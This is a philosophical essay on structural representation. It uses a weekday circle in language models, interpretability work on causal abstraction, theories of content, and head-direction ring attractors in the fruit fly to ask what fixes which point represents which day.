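Interpretability researchers faced the same problem when they tried to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The standard framework, causal abstraction, treats the algorithm as a diagram of variables that affect one another. An *alignment map* rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these to one of the algorithm's variables. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, converts the result back to ordinary activations, and lets the network finish. The map passes on that pair if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement is made to its variable.

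Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, some map passes for every algorithm. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation in every layer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
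- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map work as a lookup table of inputs, and the third lets it send each altered state to an activation that produces the required output.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, this algorithm matched language models perfectly even when the models' weights were random and they could not do the task. However, the maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names.

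Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, read the theorem as a stronger form of an old argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that under loose enough mappings almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense even under a strange map, since the map does give control over the network's output, but they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does. An explanatory map should help to predict behaviour on new inputs, so the maps that failed on new names are not explanatory.

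Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps follow the models' real performance more closely, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too, so allowing only linear maps does not solve the problem. For example, we could add to a language model a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine and has no effect on anything later. A linear map can combine that neuron with a separate direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between "man" and "woman" then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs plural after feminine subjects.

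The same paper reports a case in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, where a map slightly more flexible than a rotation located a two-dimensional "carry the one" variable that controlled the tens digit in additions. Deleting those two dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, which suggests that the model's addition hardly depended on them.

A careless linear search can also produce a weekday circle. Suppose a network represents the seven days as vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. For each of the 360 possible orders of the days round a ring, there is a plane where the projections of these vectors form a regular heptagon in that order, with radius $\sqrt{2/7}$, or about 0.53. A researcher who looks for a plane with the days in calendar order will find one, and could just as easily have found one that runs Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday. Engels and colleagues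 reduced this risk by grouping dictionary directions by their angles, without using the order of the days. One could also follow Geiger and colleagues' advice by fitting the plane to five days and checking whether the other two fall in the right places.

### Which point is Monday?

Suppose the circle is genuine and represents the days. This leaves the assignment question of which point represents which day. There are $7! = 5{,}040$ one-to-one pairings of seven points with seven days. If neighbouring points must go with neighbouring days, we can pair the first point with any of the seven days and the point beside it with either neighbour of that day. These two choices fix the rest, so $7 \times 2 = 14$ pairings remain. They are the seven rotations of the correct pairing and their seven mirror images.

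If we require a pairing to preserve "next day" and not just "adjacent day", we rule out the mirror images and seven pairings remain. "Next day" needs a direction round the ring, which distances alone don't supply. A circle in a space of thousands of dimensions has no clockwise direction of its own, because clockwise becomes anticlockwise when we look at the circle's plane from the other side. The direction could come from how the network moves an activation when it adds a day.

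One might expect a calendar task to settle the matter, but it leaves the same seven. Number the points 0 to 6, let $\sigma(k)$ be the day assigned to point $k$, and suppose that the network finds the day $n$ days later by moving $n$ points round the ring. The assignment makes every such answer correct if

$$\sigma(k+n) \equiv \sigma(k) + n \pmod 7$$

for every $k$ and $n$. Setting $k = 0$ gives $\sigma(n) \equiv \sigma(0) + n$, so the day assigned to point 0 determines all the others, and it can be any of the seven. Mirror images fail, because moving forwards round the ring would mean going back in the week. (This holds the meaning of the numbers fixed. If an interpreter may also reinterpret $n$, more assignments survive, which matters for networks trained only to add.)

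To see how a shifted assignment can still fit a model's answers, suppose that every point on the ring stands for the day after the one we usually assign to it. Given "two days after Monday", the model activates the point that now means Tuesday, moves two points on to the one that now means Thursday, and writes "Wednesday". On this reading, it represents the starting day as one day too late and then writes the day before the one it computed, so the errors cancel. This interpretation is perverse because of how the ring connects to words at the input and the output, since the ring's shape and the arithmetic are the same on both readings.

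Irregularities reduce the number of pairings that survive:

| What the pairing must preserve | Pairings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,040 |
| Adjacent days on an even ring | 14 |
| Next day on an even ring | 7 |
| The answer to "$n$ days after", for every $n$ | 7 |
| Adjacent days, with Saturday and Sunday closer together than other neighbours | 2 |
| Next day, with the same uneven spacing | 1 |
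| Adjacent days on a line from Monday to Sunday | 2 |
| Next day on the same line | 1 |

If Saturday and Sunday are closer together than the other neighbouring days, the ring still has one mirror symmetry, which swaps them and leaves Wednesday in place. A second irregularity elsewhere on the ring would usually remove that symmetry. Cutting the ring into a line with a first and a last day also leaves two ways to pair days with points, forwards and backwards.

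Uneven spacing helps only if it corresponds to something about the days. Saturday and Sunday are alike in what people do on them, so a theorist could say the ring represents this similarity as well as the order of the calendar. If their points are close only because of noise, or because the two words appear in similar sentences, there may be nothing about the days for the short gap to match. So the structure that breaks the symmetry has to be part of what the ring represents, and someone who thinks the ring represents only the order of the calendar can't use it.

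### Comparing spaces without labelled axes

Philosophers had a related dispute over whole activation spaces in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed a state-space semantics, in which concepts are points or regions in a space of neural activity and those close together have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their book *Holism* (1992) that one cannot compare positions in two people's spaces without knowing that the axes stand for the same things. If one axis stands for brightness in your brain and loudness in mine, equal coordinates would not show that our concepts are similar in meaning. But saying what an axis stands for assigns it a content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

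In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a way to compare spaces without labelling their axes. They trained small networks, with different input codes and numbers of hidden units, to classify colours. For each network they listed the distances between the activations for every pair of colours, then calculated how closely the lists from two networks matched. They often matched closely, even when the networks' individual units had nothing in common. Distances don't change when an analyst rotates the axes, so this method is a good answer to the demand for labelled dimensions.

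Laakso and Cottrell's method still needs labels, but on the points rather than the axes. To line up two lists of distances, they had to know which activation in each network came from which colour. This works for deciding whether two networks organise colours alike, but it doesn't explain what makes a given activation stand for red. If we hid the colour names, some other pairing of the points might fit as well or better. On a ring of evenly spaced weekdays, other pairings would certainly fit as well, since all 14 rotations and reflections of the ring give exactly the same distances.

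The same caution applies to language models. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between three language models' activations for colour words and a standard map of perceived colour. There too, the words determined which activation was matched with which colour.

### Matching two structures with the labels hidden

Can similarities alone recover the pairing? If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in one system and $D'$ holds the distances in another, we can look for the pairing $\sigma$ that minimises

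$$\sum_{i,j} \left(D_{ij} - D'_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\right)^2.$$

For two evenly spaced weekday rings of the same size, this sum is zero for 14 pairings, and further computation cannot single one out. For a lopsided structure, the sum may have a single minimum.

Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested this idea on everyday concepts in 2020. They derived one set of similarities from how words occur together in text and another from how objects occur together in images. When more words were paired with the correct objects, the two sets tended to agree more closely, and this relationship grew stronger as the number of concepts increased. A learner could in principle use it to work out which words go with which kinds of object, without anyone pointing to examples.

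Genji Kawakita and colleagues did something similar with people's judgements of how alike 93 colours are. Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, minimises a version of the sum above but allows partial matches along the way. Without using colour labels, it correctly aligned groups of people with typical colour vision, but it could not align colour-blind people with them. In a later comparison with language models, the similarity ratings of people with typical vision aligned well with GPT-4's and less well with GPT-3.5's.

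Hues form a circle, but the 93 colours also differed in ways other than hue, and perceived similarity is not uniform. Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that a rich, irregular structure can determine an assignment that an even ring leaves open. They provide less evidence on the domain question. The researchers chose two systems that they already knew to concern the same concepts or colours, and a good alignment between them wouldn't show whether both concern colours or colour words. The GPT result is also about the ratings that the models wrote, and their internal activations could have a different geometry.

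### Adding causes to resemblance

The weekday ring is too regular for this method to work, so something besides its shape has to determine which of the 14 pairings is correct. If texts about Monday cause the activation to be at a particular point, only two pairings remain, the correct one and its mirror image. A causal link for any second day rules out the mirror image. An animal's head-direction cells, which track the way it is facing, similarly depend on landmarks to anchor them.

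Mixed theories of content build on this division of labour. *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (Bartels, 2006) argues that homomorphism determines what a representation could represent, and a causal or intentional mechanism determines its actual target. *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism* (Pero and Suárez, 2016) replies that homomorphism still cannot account for misrepresentation. The weekday case shows why error is a problem. If a text about Tuesday puts the activation at Wednesday's point, and we pair each activation with the day in the text that caused it, the pairing no longer preserves the order of the week. A theory that required a perfect match would then imply that the ring doesn't represent the days at all, when we wanted to say only that it got one of them wrong.

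Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) offers more help here because it starts from biological functions. For Neander, a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. She adds that a system can have the function of producing a range of states whose similarities match the similarities among their causes. A particular response can then be wrong without changing what the states represent. On a theory like this, a network could have points on a ring reliably linked to Monday and Tuesday, and the structure of the ring would determine which days the other five points represent. An activation at Wednesday's point would still represent Wednesday, even if a text about Tuesday had caused it.

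Structure makes a real contribution on this view, since it reduces the number of anchors needed from seven to two. But we still need an account of what fixes the anchors, and this brings back the problems of causal theories. The word "Monday" is the most reliable cause of a language model's activation landing on Monday's point, so the same two links could just as well anchor the ring to the names of the days rather than to the days themselves.

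## When a correspondence is used, and when relations themselves represent

A network could contain a ring of points that matches the week, with two of the points reliably linked to Monday and Tuesday, and still not use the ring, just as the owner of Yetman's map of Toronto ignores the streets on it. Defenders of structural theories disagree about what a network must do to exploit a match, so a weekday circle that easily meets one account's requirements may not meet another's.

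### Conditions on use

Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, which Artiga restates, has two main conditions. Some component of the system must be causally sensitive to the relation between vehicles, so that changing the relation would change later processing or behaviour. The correspondence must also help to explain how the system succeeds at a task that evolution, learning or training has shaped it to perform. For example, a driver measures the gap between the dots for Paris and Berlin on a paper map and buys enough fuel for the trip. The driver arrives because gaps between dots correspond to distances between cities.

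These conditions rule out most of the trivial matches. They exclude the invented order of thermometer heights that ran 12, 44, 5 because nothing responds to it. They also exclude the match between a weekday ring and the seven notes of a scale, because it explains none of a network's success on calendar questions. The conditions presuppose a task, and Williams discusses what tasks training gives a language model.

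Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call structural similarity a "fuel of success". They explain the phrase with an interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. Similarity is therefore causally relevant to success if making a system's internal structure more or less like its target would make the system more or less successful. This definition suggests an experiment, whereas Shea's sensitivity condition describes a part to look for in the mechanism.

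If disrupting a correspondence lowers performance, that is good evidence that the correspondence was used, but only if each element still represents the same thing. Imagine a fire panel with seven numbered lamps, stacked in the order of the floors. If an electrician swaps the wires behind lamps 2 and 5, the column of lamps matches the building less well and firefighters go to the wrong floor. But they would do so even if they ignored the lamps' positions and read only the numbers. If the electrician instead moves each lamp together with its number and wires, the column is out of order but every number is still right, so only firefighters who judge by height will make mistakes.

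In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) argue that a representational mechanism must not only exploit a match but also be able to evaluate its information, for instance by checking several sources for consistency. A typewriter responds to keystrokes but not to the meaning of the typed sentence. By this standard, a network with a weekday circle would qualify only if it could detect conflicts, such as a text in which the weekday does not fit the date.

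### Why simple detectors seem to qualify

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey asked what role a state must play in a scientific theory to count as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Nephrons and hormones already explain the filtering, so calling anything in the kidney a representation adds nothing. Ramsey held that internal models meet the challenge because they share a structure with some external system, while detectors fail it because they work only as triggers. Morgan replies that the two notions, properly defined, apply to the same states, and that even plants contain such states.

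Maley reports that Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro reached a similar conclusion with an argument about a spring scale. The scale's spring stretches smoothly with weight, so its lengths match weights in order. We can replace the spring with one that stretches in steps of one gram, then of two grams, and so on, and the lengths still match weights in order after each change. Eventually the spring stretches only once, at 100 kilograms, and the scale has become a detector of heavy objects. If none of the replacements destroyed the structural representation, the detector is also a structural representation.

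Marco Facchin went further in 2021, arguing that every working detector has a structural match with what it detects and depends on that match. A garage door's infrared sensor has only two states, but over an afternoon the times when it switches match the times when cars arrive and leave. A sensor whose states did not change in step with its target would not detect it.

Artiga suspects that these critics and the defenders are talking at cross purposes, because the critics assume a much weaker notion of use. Facchin has since reached a related diagnosis. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, distinguishes four things that philosophers have called structural representations:

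- A *structural map* is a single vehicle whose parts are related in the same pattern as the parts of its target, as on a map of Europe.
- A *structural simulation* is a computation whose steps match changes in its target. For example, a shop's program may subtract sales from stock to get the new stock.
- A *structural space* is the range of states open to a graded detector, such as the heights of a thermometer's column.
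- *Structural dynamics* is a match over time, like the garage sensor's.

Facchin now says it was a mistake to count detectors as structural maps, because no single state of a detector resembles its target. The weekday circle is not a structural map for the same reason. The thousands of coordinates in the activation for Tuesday are not arranged like a week, and the circle appears only when we compare the activations that different texts produce. So the circle is at best a structural space. A circuit that takes Tuesday's point and "two days later" and produces Thursday's point would also be a structural simulation.

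Facchin separates two questions that these arguments tend to mix, why a state has any content and why it has one content and not another. Most of the dispute about detectors concerns the first question. The dispute still matters for a curve's content, because if a detector for each day would do everything a ring does, the ring's shape has no obvious role in determining what its points represent.

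### From using states to using relations

Artiga sets out five definitions of structural representation, each adding a requirement to the one before. The last column of the table applies them to the week.

| What the system must do | Artiga's example | A weekday circuit that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Use the vehicles, where the match explains why each occurs at the right time | A cricket's ultrasound cell | Monday's point occurs in texts about Monday and leads to a suitable continuation |
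| Use the relation between vehicles as well | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | A step from one day's point to another's succeeds because of how the points are spaced |
| Contain a component that responds to the relation | Neurons that fire in step | A unit responds to the angle between two active day points |
| Perform different mathematical operations on the vehicles | Insects that match a remembered view | Units find the gap between two days and add it to a third |
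| Do this without being driven by current input | Rats that plan routes with place cells | Units do the same for days that the text has not mentioned |

The cricket's cell meets only the weakest definition. Each of its two states is useful because it correlates with the right external condition, and nothing uses the ratio between the states.

Bees use a relation between internal states. They can learn to connect yellow with nectar, and the strength of the connection between the two states should match how dependably yellow flowers provide food. Artiga imagines a child who paints every flower in a garden pink. Bees from a nearby nest learn to connect pink with nectar, and when the paint wears off they have no reliable way to find food. Bees beside a field of sunflowers do well because the strength of their connection still matches how dependably the color indicates food. The bee doesn't need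 another component to measure that strength.

Synchronised neurons would meet that requirement too. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, separate cells respond to the colours and the shapes, and the brain has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. One hypothesis is that cells for properties of the same object fire in synchrony. In an experiment on an awake macaque, two neurons synchronised when a single bar crossed both their receptive fields, the areas of the visual field to which they respond, but not when two separate bars did. Other neurons can respond to this synchrony. If the hypothesis is right, the timing relation has its own content, roughly "these properties belong to the same thing".

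Synchrony always has that one meaning, so the fourth definition requires more varied operations. Many insects store a snapshot of the view from a place with food. Later they compare it with what they currently see and move to reduce the difference, which indicates how far away the food is. In some models the insect subtracts one averaged landmark vector from another, and in others it compares patterns of brightness.

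Artiga uses these definitions to set defenders of structural representation a problem. Under a weak definition, simple detectors or pairs of connected detectors count as structural representations. A strong definition adds requirements that may explain by themselves why the system seems to represent anything. For example, if a rat can plan a route through places that are out of sight, that is a good reason to credit it with representations, whatever we think about structure. A system can also meet one of the requirements without meeting them all. A body clock can keep time for days without daylight, so it works without current input, but it may only detect the time of day.

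This is a strong challenge to the claim that structural representations are one distinctive kind. Artiga leaves aside what determines content, and a theory of that doesn't need the definitions to pick out a single kind. The definitions describe circuits whose operation depends to different degrees on the arrangement of the points, and a theory can appeal to the arrangement to explain content only where the operation depends on it at least partly.

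### When a look-up list is enough

In Artiga's test for use, we weaken the match between the relations while keeping each vehicle tied to its item, and see whether the system does worse. This is like moving the lamps together with their numbers. Suppose an injection makes a cricket's cell fire 100 times faster when ultrasound is present, instead of 50. The cricket should escape bats as well as before, so it was not using the ratio.

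Even a literal map in the brain could fail the test. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One explanation is that such cells need strong connections to each other, and short connections use less energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, we could move the cells without changing what they respond to or connect to, and the animal would see just as well.

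A thought experiment supports the same point. A photoreceptor fires at different rates for different intensities of light. We can list each rate with its corresponding intensity and its effect on later cells. This list explains how the photoreceptor does its job without including any relation between rates. Artiga argues that we could change those relations in any way, provided that each rate still corresponded to one intensity, and that the relations therefore play no part in how the photoreceptor does its job.

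The list alone cannot support this argument, because one can write a list for any system with finitely many states. Suppose two circuits answer questions such as "What day is three days after Monday?", with numbers from one to six. The same list of 42 answers describes both. A *list circuit* has a separate unit for each day's point and a stored answer for each combination of day and number. A *turning circuit* moves the active point the required number of sevenths round the ring and outputs the day where it lands.

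We can now swap the points for Tuesday and Friday, adjusting both circuits so that texts about Tuesday still produce Tuesday's point and that point still leads to the word "Tuesday". The list circuit still answers all 42 questions correctly. The turning circuit correctly answers only the 20 in which neither the starting day nor the correct answer is Tuesday or Friday. Only the turning circuit depends on how the points are arranged, and we could not have learned this from the two circuits' answers before the swap.

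Such a swap would be hard to make in a trained network. A neuron's location in the cortex is separate from its connections, so in principle a researcher could change one without the other. In a layer of a network, an activation's location is the only information that later layers receive. If a researcher moves Tuesday's activation to Friday's location, later layers will process it as Friday in either circuit, so the resulting mistakes will not distinguish the two circuits. A fair test must also change how later layers use the locations. Retraining those layers is risky because they may learn a different method that hides the original one.

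The turning circuit passes Artiga's test, but it has no component that compares two days. One point is active before the turn and another after it, and the circuit only has to carry out the turn. So it uses the spacing of the points without meeting Shea's sensitivity condition.

### Organised families

Shea's *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* describes the *organised family*, an intermediate category that fits this circuit. Shea adapts the term from Peter Godfrey-Smith. In an organised family, one systematic rule assigns contents to all the vehicles, so that similar vehicles have similar contents, and only one member occurs at a time. Shea reserves "structural representation" for a complex representation in which a relation between vehicles itself represents a relation between the things they stand for.

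In Paul Revere's signal during the American Revolution, one lantern meant that the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The two signals had separate meanings, and it did not matter that two is one more than one. Shea calls this a nominal system. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, the signals would have formed an organised family, since similar brightnesses would have stood for similar numbers of soldiers.

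Honeybees use a system of the organised kind when a returning bee dances to tell others where nectar is, with more waggles meaning a greater distance. The difference between three waggles and four corresponds to a difference in distance, but on the standard account no bee compares two dances, so that relation represents nothing. The rule still has advantages over separate signals. Even if no bee had ever found nectar 400 metres away, the first four-waggle dance would send the others the right distance. A small error in counting the waggles would also cause only a small error in the distance flown.

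Shea's main example is a circuit that adds. Two neurons each fire at a rate proportional to the number of objects in one of two groups, and a third fires at the sum of their rates, so it represents the total. The circuit depends on how firing rates vary with number throughout the range, but no part of it uses the relation between the two input rates to represent anything. On a map, by contrast, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two places. Shea finds a similar case in the chains of place cells that a rat may use to plan a route.

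The boundary is less clear for subtraction, which Shea lists among the things that firing rates can calculate. A neuron that fired at the difference between two rates would respond the same way to 10 and 7 as to 20 and 17, which looks like sensitivity to a relation. Artiga's insects, which subtract a current view from a stored one, count as sensitive to a relation for this kind of reason. One could therefore say that a component responds to a relation when its output stays the same as long as the relation does, even if both vehicles change. Subtracting neurons meet this condition, unlike adding neurons.

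Under Shea's distinctions, a weekday circle with one active point at a time can be classified in two ways, depending on how later layers use the points. If later layers only sort activations into seven regions, the points are nominal, like Revere's lanterns, even if they form a neat ring. If later layers treat nearby points in similar ways, or turn them as the turning circuit does, the points form an organised family. The angle between two points doesn't represent anything in either case. The turning circuit gets from Tuesday to Wednesday correctly without representing that Wednesday follows Tuesday.

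An organised family can still make it easier to determine what each point stands for. Shea traces the content of most such families to correlations between a range of vehicles and a range of conditions, and expects a theory of content to assign contents by a rule for the whole range. On an even ring, the simplest rule is

$$\theta = \theta_0 \pm \frac{2\pi k}{7},$$

where $k$ is the number of the day, counting from Monday as 0. The same two anchors as in the theory based on Neander's fix $\theta_0$ and the sign, but here no relation has to represent anything. The regular shape does its work by justifying a single rule.

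The rule does not determine which domain is represented. Shea notes that if the two input neurons' firing rates also varied with the surface area of the objects, the same adding circuit would be suited to calculating total area. The task then has to help determine whether the circuit represents number or area. A ring whose positions vary with both days and their names is ambiguous in the same way.

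### Maley's objection to the distinction

Maley argues that analog representation and structural representation are the same thing: both represent magnitudes with magnitudes in a way that preserves their order. As *Structural and Analog Representation* points out, a column of liquid 74 centimetres high is taller than one of 73, whereas the digits "74" on a display are only a different pattern from "73". Maps and photographs are more complicated because they vary along more dimensions. In a grey photograph, for example, brightness varies with horizontal and vertical position as it does in the scene.

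Maley also separates a representation from the computations that a system performs on it. A simple anemometer represents wind speed by how fast it spins and does little more than count the turns. The Norden bombsight, a mechanical device for aiming bombs, represented wind speed by the angle of a dial and combined it with other quantities through several thousand moving parts. Both representations are analog, regardless of what the device computes with them. Maley therefore holds that Shea's sensitivity condition concerns computation and should not be part of the definition.

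So a weekday circle can be a structural representation even if only one point is active at a time, since the liquid in a thermometer also has only one height at a time. We would still need independent evidence that the circle represents anything. Maley's account is about types of representation, and he accepts that a structural match does not show that something is a representation or determine what it represents.

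Maley's definition, however, does not easily fit a circle. It requires magnitudes in a total order, so that one of any two different values is greater, and Facchin describes structural spaces in the same way. The days of the week have no such order, because Thursday comes both after Monday and before the next Monday. The hands of a clock, which Maley counts as analog, also return to where they started. We could instead treat the distance between points on the ring as the relevant magnitude, since it is ordered and increases as two days go from one to two to three days apart. But distance belongs to a pair of points, whereas the height of the liquid in a thermometer belongs to a single state. If only one point is active, the system contains no distance to read at that moment.

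Maley's reply to the spring-scale argument is useful for distinguishing circles from separate detectors. Consider two devices that stop a supermarket conveyor belt when an item reaches the end. One measures the distance to the nearest item and switches off the motor below a threshold. It could easily report the distance more finely, so it is a limiting case of an analog representation. The other stops the belt when an item interrupts a beam of light, and Maley argues that it has no finer scale to recover because an item cannot be more or less present. (A real beam has some width, so an item could block half of it, but that would measure overlap and not presence.)

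Two units that both detect Monday can differ in whether a graded quantity underlies their yes-or-no output. If the days lie on a circle, a unit with a suitable threshold along the Monday direction detects only Monday, but without the threshold its output would fall gradually for days further from Monday. If the seven day directions are instead at right angles to each other, the same unit without its threshold gives 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day.

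Part of the disagreement between Maley and Shea is about words, and Maley says that it doesn't much matter which name we use. But suppose a thermometer read 15 degrees yesterday and reads 20 today, and nobody compares the readings. The remaining substantive question is whether the difference in the liquid's height represents a difference in temperature. Shea would say no. Maley can say that the heights preserve the difference and make it available, but that doesn't show that anything in the system represents it. Shea's stricter usage seems better for describing what a network represents, as opposed to what one could learn from it.

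### Comparing vectors in attention

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, accepts Maley's argument for homomorphisms over isomorphisms but distinguishes analog from structural representation. Adding dimensions along which a medium can vary doesn't add operations that use them, so some of the variation may go unused. On Mallory's view, a circle with one active point can therefore be an analog representation, but it is a structural one only if some computation acts on relations between points.

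Mallory argues that attention supplies such computations in a transformer. Each block has several attention heads, which compare the vectors of pairs of tokens. A head multiplies one token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query and an earlier token's vector by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query and the key is a score, which determines how much information flows from the earlier token to the later one. An older recurrent network compresses the text so far into a single state and has no built-in operation for comparing two words' vectors, although it might learn to make some comparisons indirectly.

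A text that mentions both Tuesday and Monday can have a weekday point active at each of those tokens. Suppose a head's two matrices together turn the weekday plane by an angle $\varphi$ and otherwise only rescale it. If the later token's day is at angle $\theta_i$ and the earlier token's day at $\theta_j$, the plane contributes

$$s_{ij} = c\,\cos(\theta_j - \theta_i - \varphi)$$

to the score, where $c$ is a positive constant. Let $\varphi$ be a seventh of a turn and $c$ be 1. A later mention of Monday then scores 1.00 with an earlier mention of Tuesday, 0.62 with Monday or Wednesday, −0.22 with Sunday or Thursday, and −0.90 with Friday or Saturday. Friday and Saturday score the same as Monday and Tuesday. The head's response therefore depends on the relation between the days and not on which days they are. If this helped the model to connect an event on Monday with one on the following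 day, the angle between two points would be a good candidate for representing that one day follows another.

An attention head may ignore the weekday plane, and its scores may have no consistent relation to the calendar. A head could also pick out the next day if the seven day vectors were at right angles, because it could set the score for each of the 49 pairs separately. In the plane, the four numbers in a two-by-two matrix determine all 49 scores, so the head cannot raise the score for one pair without affecting others. A list of scores would describe both heads, but the geometry explains why the scores in the plane vary together.

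The same circle can also have different roles within one transformer block. The small network after attention processes one token's vector at a time, so for it the weekday points may form only an organised family. But for an attention head that compares the days at two tokens, the angle between the points may itself represent something.

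## Head-direction rings and grid-cell codes in the brain

In some brain circuits, researchers can watch activity move round a ring, push it to another point, and change which direction in the world that point represents. They can therefore study the arrangement of the points separately from what each point represents, which is difficult in a trained language model. The best understood of these circuits contain head-direction cells. Each cell fires most when the animal faces one direction, and together the cells cover the whole circle.

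### How a ring of neurons keeps a direction

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) write in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* that a circuit storing heading must hold only one direction at a time, keep that direction in darkness, and change it by the right amount when the animal turns.

The leading model of such a circuit is the ring attractor. The model arranges the cells in a circle by the direction each one prefers, regardless of where they lie in the brain. Each cell excites its near neighbours, and activity anywhere in the ring inhibits every cell. The activity gathers into a single patch, called a bump, whose position on the circle stands for the heading.

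A ring of eight cells is enough to see how this works. Let each cell receive a constant input of 2, plus its own activity and that of its two neighbours, minus the total activity of the ring. Its activity $r_i$ then moves towards this sum, or towards zero if the sum is negative:

$$\tau \frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \Big[\,2 + r_{i-1} + r_i + r_{i+1} - \sum_j r_j\,\Big]_+$$

Suppose three neighbouring cells have activities of 1, 2 and 1, and the others are silent. The total is 4. The middle cell receives 2 + 4 − 4 = 2, and the cells beside it receive 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so all three stay as they are. The next cells out receive 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and stay silent. The bump therefore persists without any input that favours its position. Two separate bumps cannot last, because if one is slightly larger it excites itself more, and the extra inhibition silences the other.

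The bump can also rest between cells. Activities of 0.5, 2 and 1.5 also sustain themselves, as do 0, 2 and 2, which put the centre of the bump halfway between two cells. Eight cells can therefore hold a continuous range of directions, but only if their connections are carefully balanced. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* (2024) examines this possibility in the fly, whose compass has far fewer neurons than a mammal's.

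The model needs turning signals to move the bump. Suppose a right turn switches on a second set of cells, each of which passes one ring cell's activity to its right-hand neighbour. When the activities are 1, 2 and 1, the cell to the right of the peak gets more of this extra input than the cell to the left, so the bump moves right until the turn ends. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports that a separate population of neurons in the fly carries angular velocity signals that move the bump in this way.

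If the bump moves in proportion to the speed of the turn, $\omega$, its position adds up all the turns so far:

$$b(t) = b(0) + \int_0^t \omega\, dt'.$$

The ring and the turning signals do not determine $b(0)$, because the connections depend only on how far apart two cells are. Only the rotation is left undetermined, as with an evenly spaced weekday circle whose direction is known.

### The fruit fly's compass

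In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman reported a bump of this kind in the fruit fly. They held a fly's head in place while it walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen whose picture turned as the fly turned the ball. They used a microscope to record activity in neurons that fill the wedges of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. Later papers call these EPG neurons or compass neurons. When the screen showed one bright stripe, a single bump moved around the ellipsoid body as the stripe moved around the fly.

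Several results suggest that the bump does more than mark where the stripe falls on the eye. A scene with many features still produced one bump of about the same width, whereas a map of the scene should have produced a broader and more complicated pattern. In complete darkness, the bump followed the fly's turning movements, with errors that often built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes kept its position for more than 30 seconds.

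The angle between the bump and the stripe differed from fly to fly. A fly's offset is the bump's angle minus the fly's heading, with both angles measured clockwise. If one fly has an offset of 40 degrees and another has one of 200, a bump at 90 degrees corresponds to a heading of 50 degrees in the first fly and 250 in the second. The offset occasionally changed between trials but seldom within one. So someone who knew the ring's wiring perfectly but nothing about a particular fly's history could not say which heading each wedge stood for.

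When Seelig and Jayaraman suddenly moved the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, the bump usually moved to match, keeping the same offset. The bump also followed the stripe when they changed how far the picture turned for each turn of the ball. So landmarks normally override the running total of turns. When they showed two identical stripes at positions corresponding to opposite points on the ring, there was still one bump, but in a few cases it switched from one offset to another. This scene is symmetric, so it doesn't fully determine the offset.

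Kim and colleagues created artificial bumps by shining a laser on a chosen part of the ring in flies whose compass neurons were activated by light. As the new bump grew, the old one shrank and disappeared. After the laser went off, the artificial bump settled at a natural height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. The results fitted a ring with narrow local excitation and broad, even inhibition. A circuit in which the strongest cell silences all the others should have let the bump vanish and reappear far away.

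Kim and colleagues used a laser to move the bump while the fly's heading stayed the same, so if the bump represents heading, they made it represent the wrong one. But moving the bump had little effect on how the fly flew, and in darkness the bump seldom followed these tethered flies' turns. The experiment is therefore excellent evidence about how the ring works, but poor evidence that the fly steers by it. Better evidence for that comes from genetic experiments showing that flies need these cells to navigate, which are cited in *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction* (Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues, 2025).

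### How landmarks set the offset

Visual landmarks act on the ring through inhibitory neurons, each of which responds to a particular part of the view and connects to every compass neuron. When a visual neuron and a compass neuron are active together, the inhibition between them weakens. The next time the landmark appears in the same part of the view, it inhibits the compass neurons that were active with that visual neuron less than the others, and the bump moves to them. Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, found that such learning also lets a fly that has seen only part of a new scene complete a partial compass.

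The fly's compass fits the mixed theories of content well, because its turning signals preserve the spacing of headings and its landmark connections anchor the arrangement to the scene.

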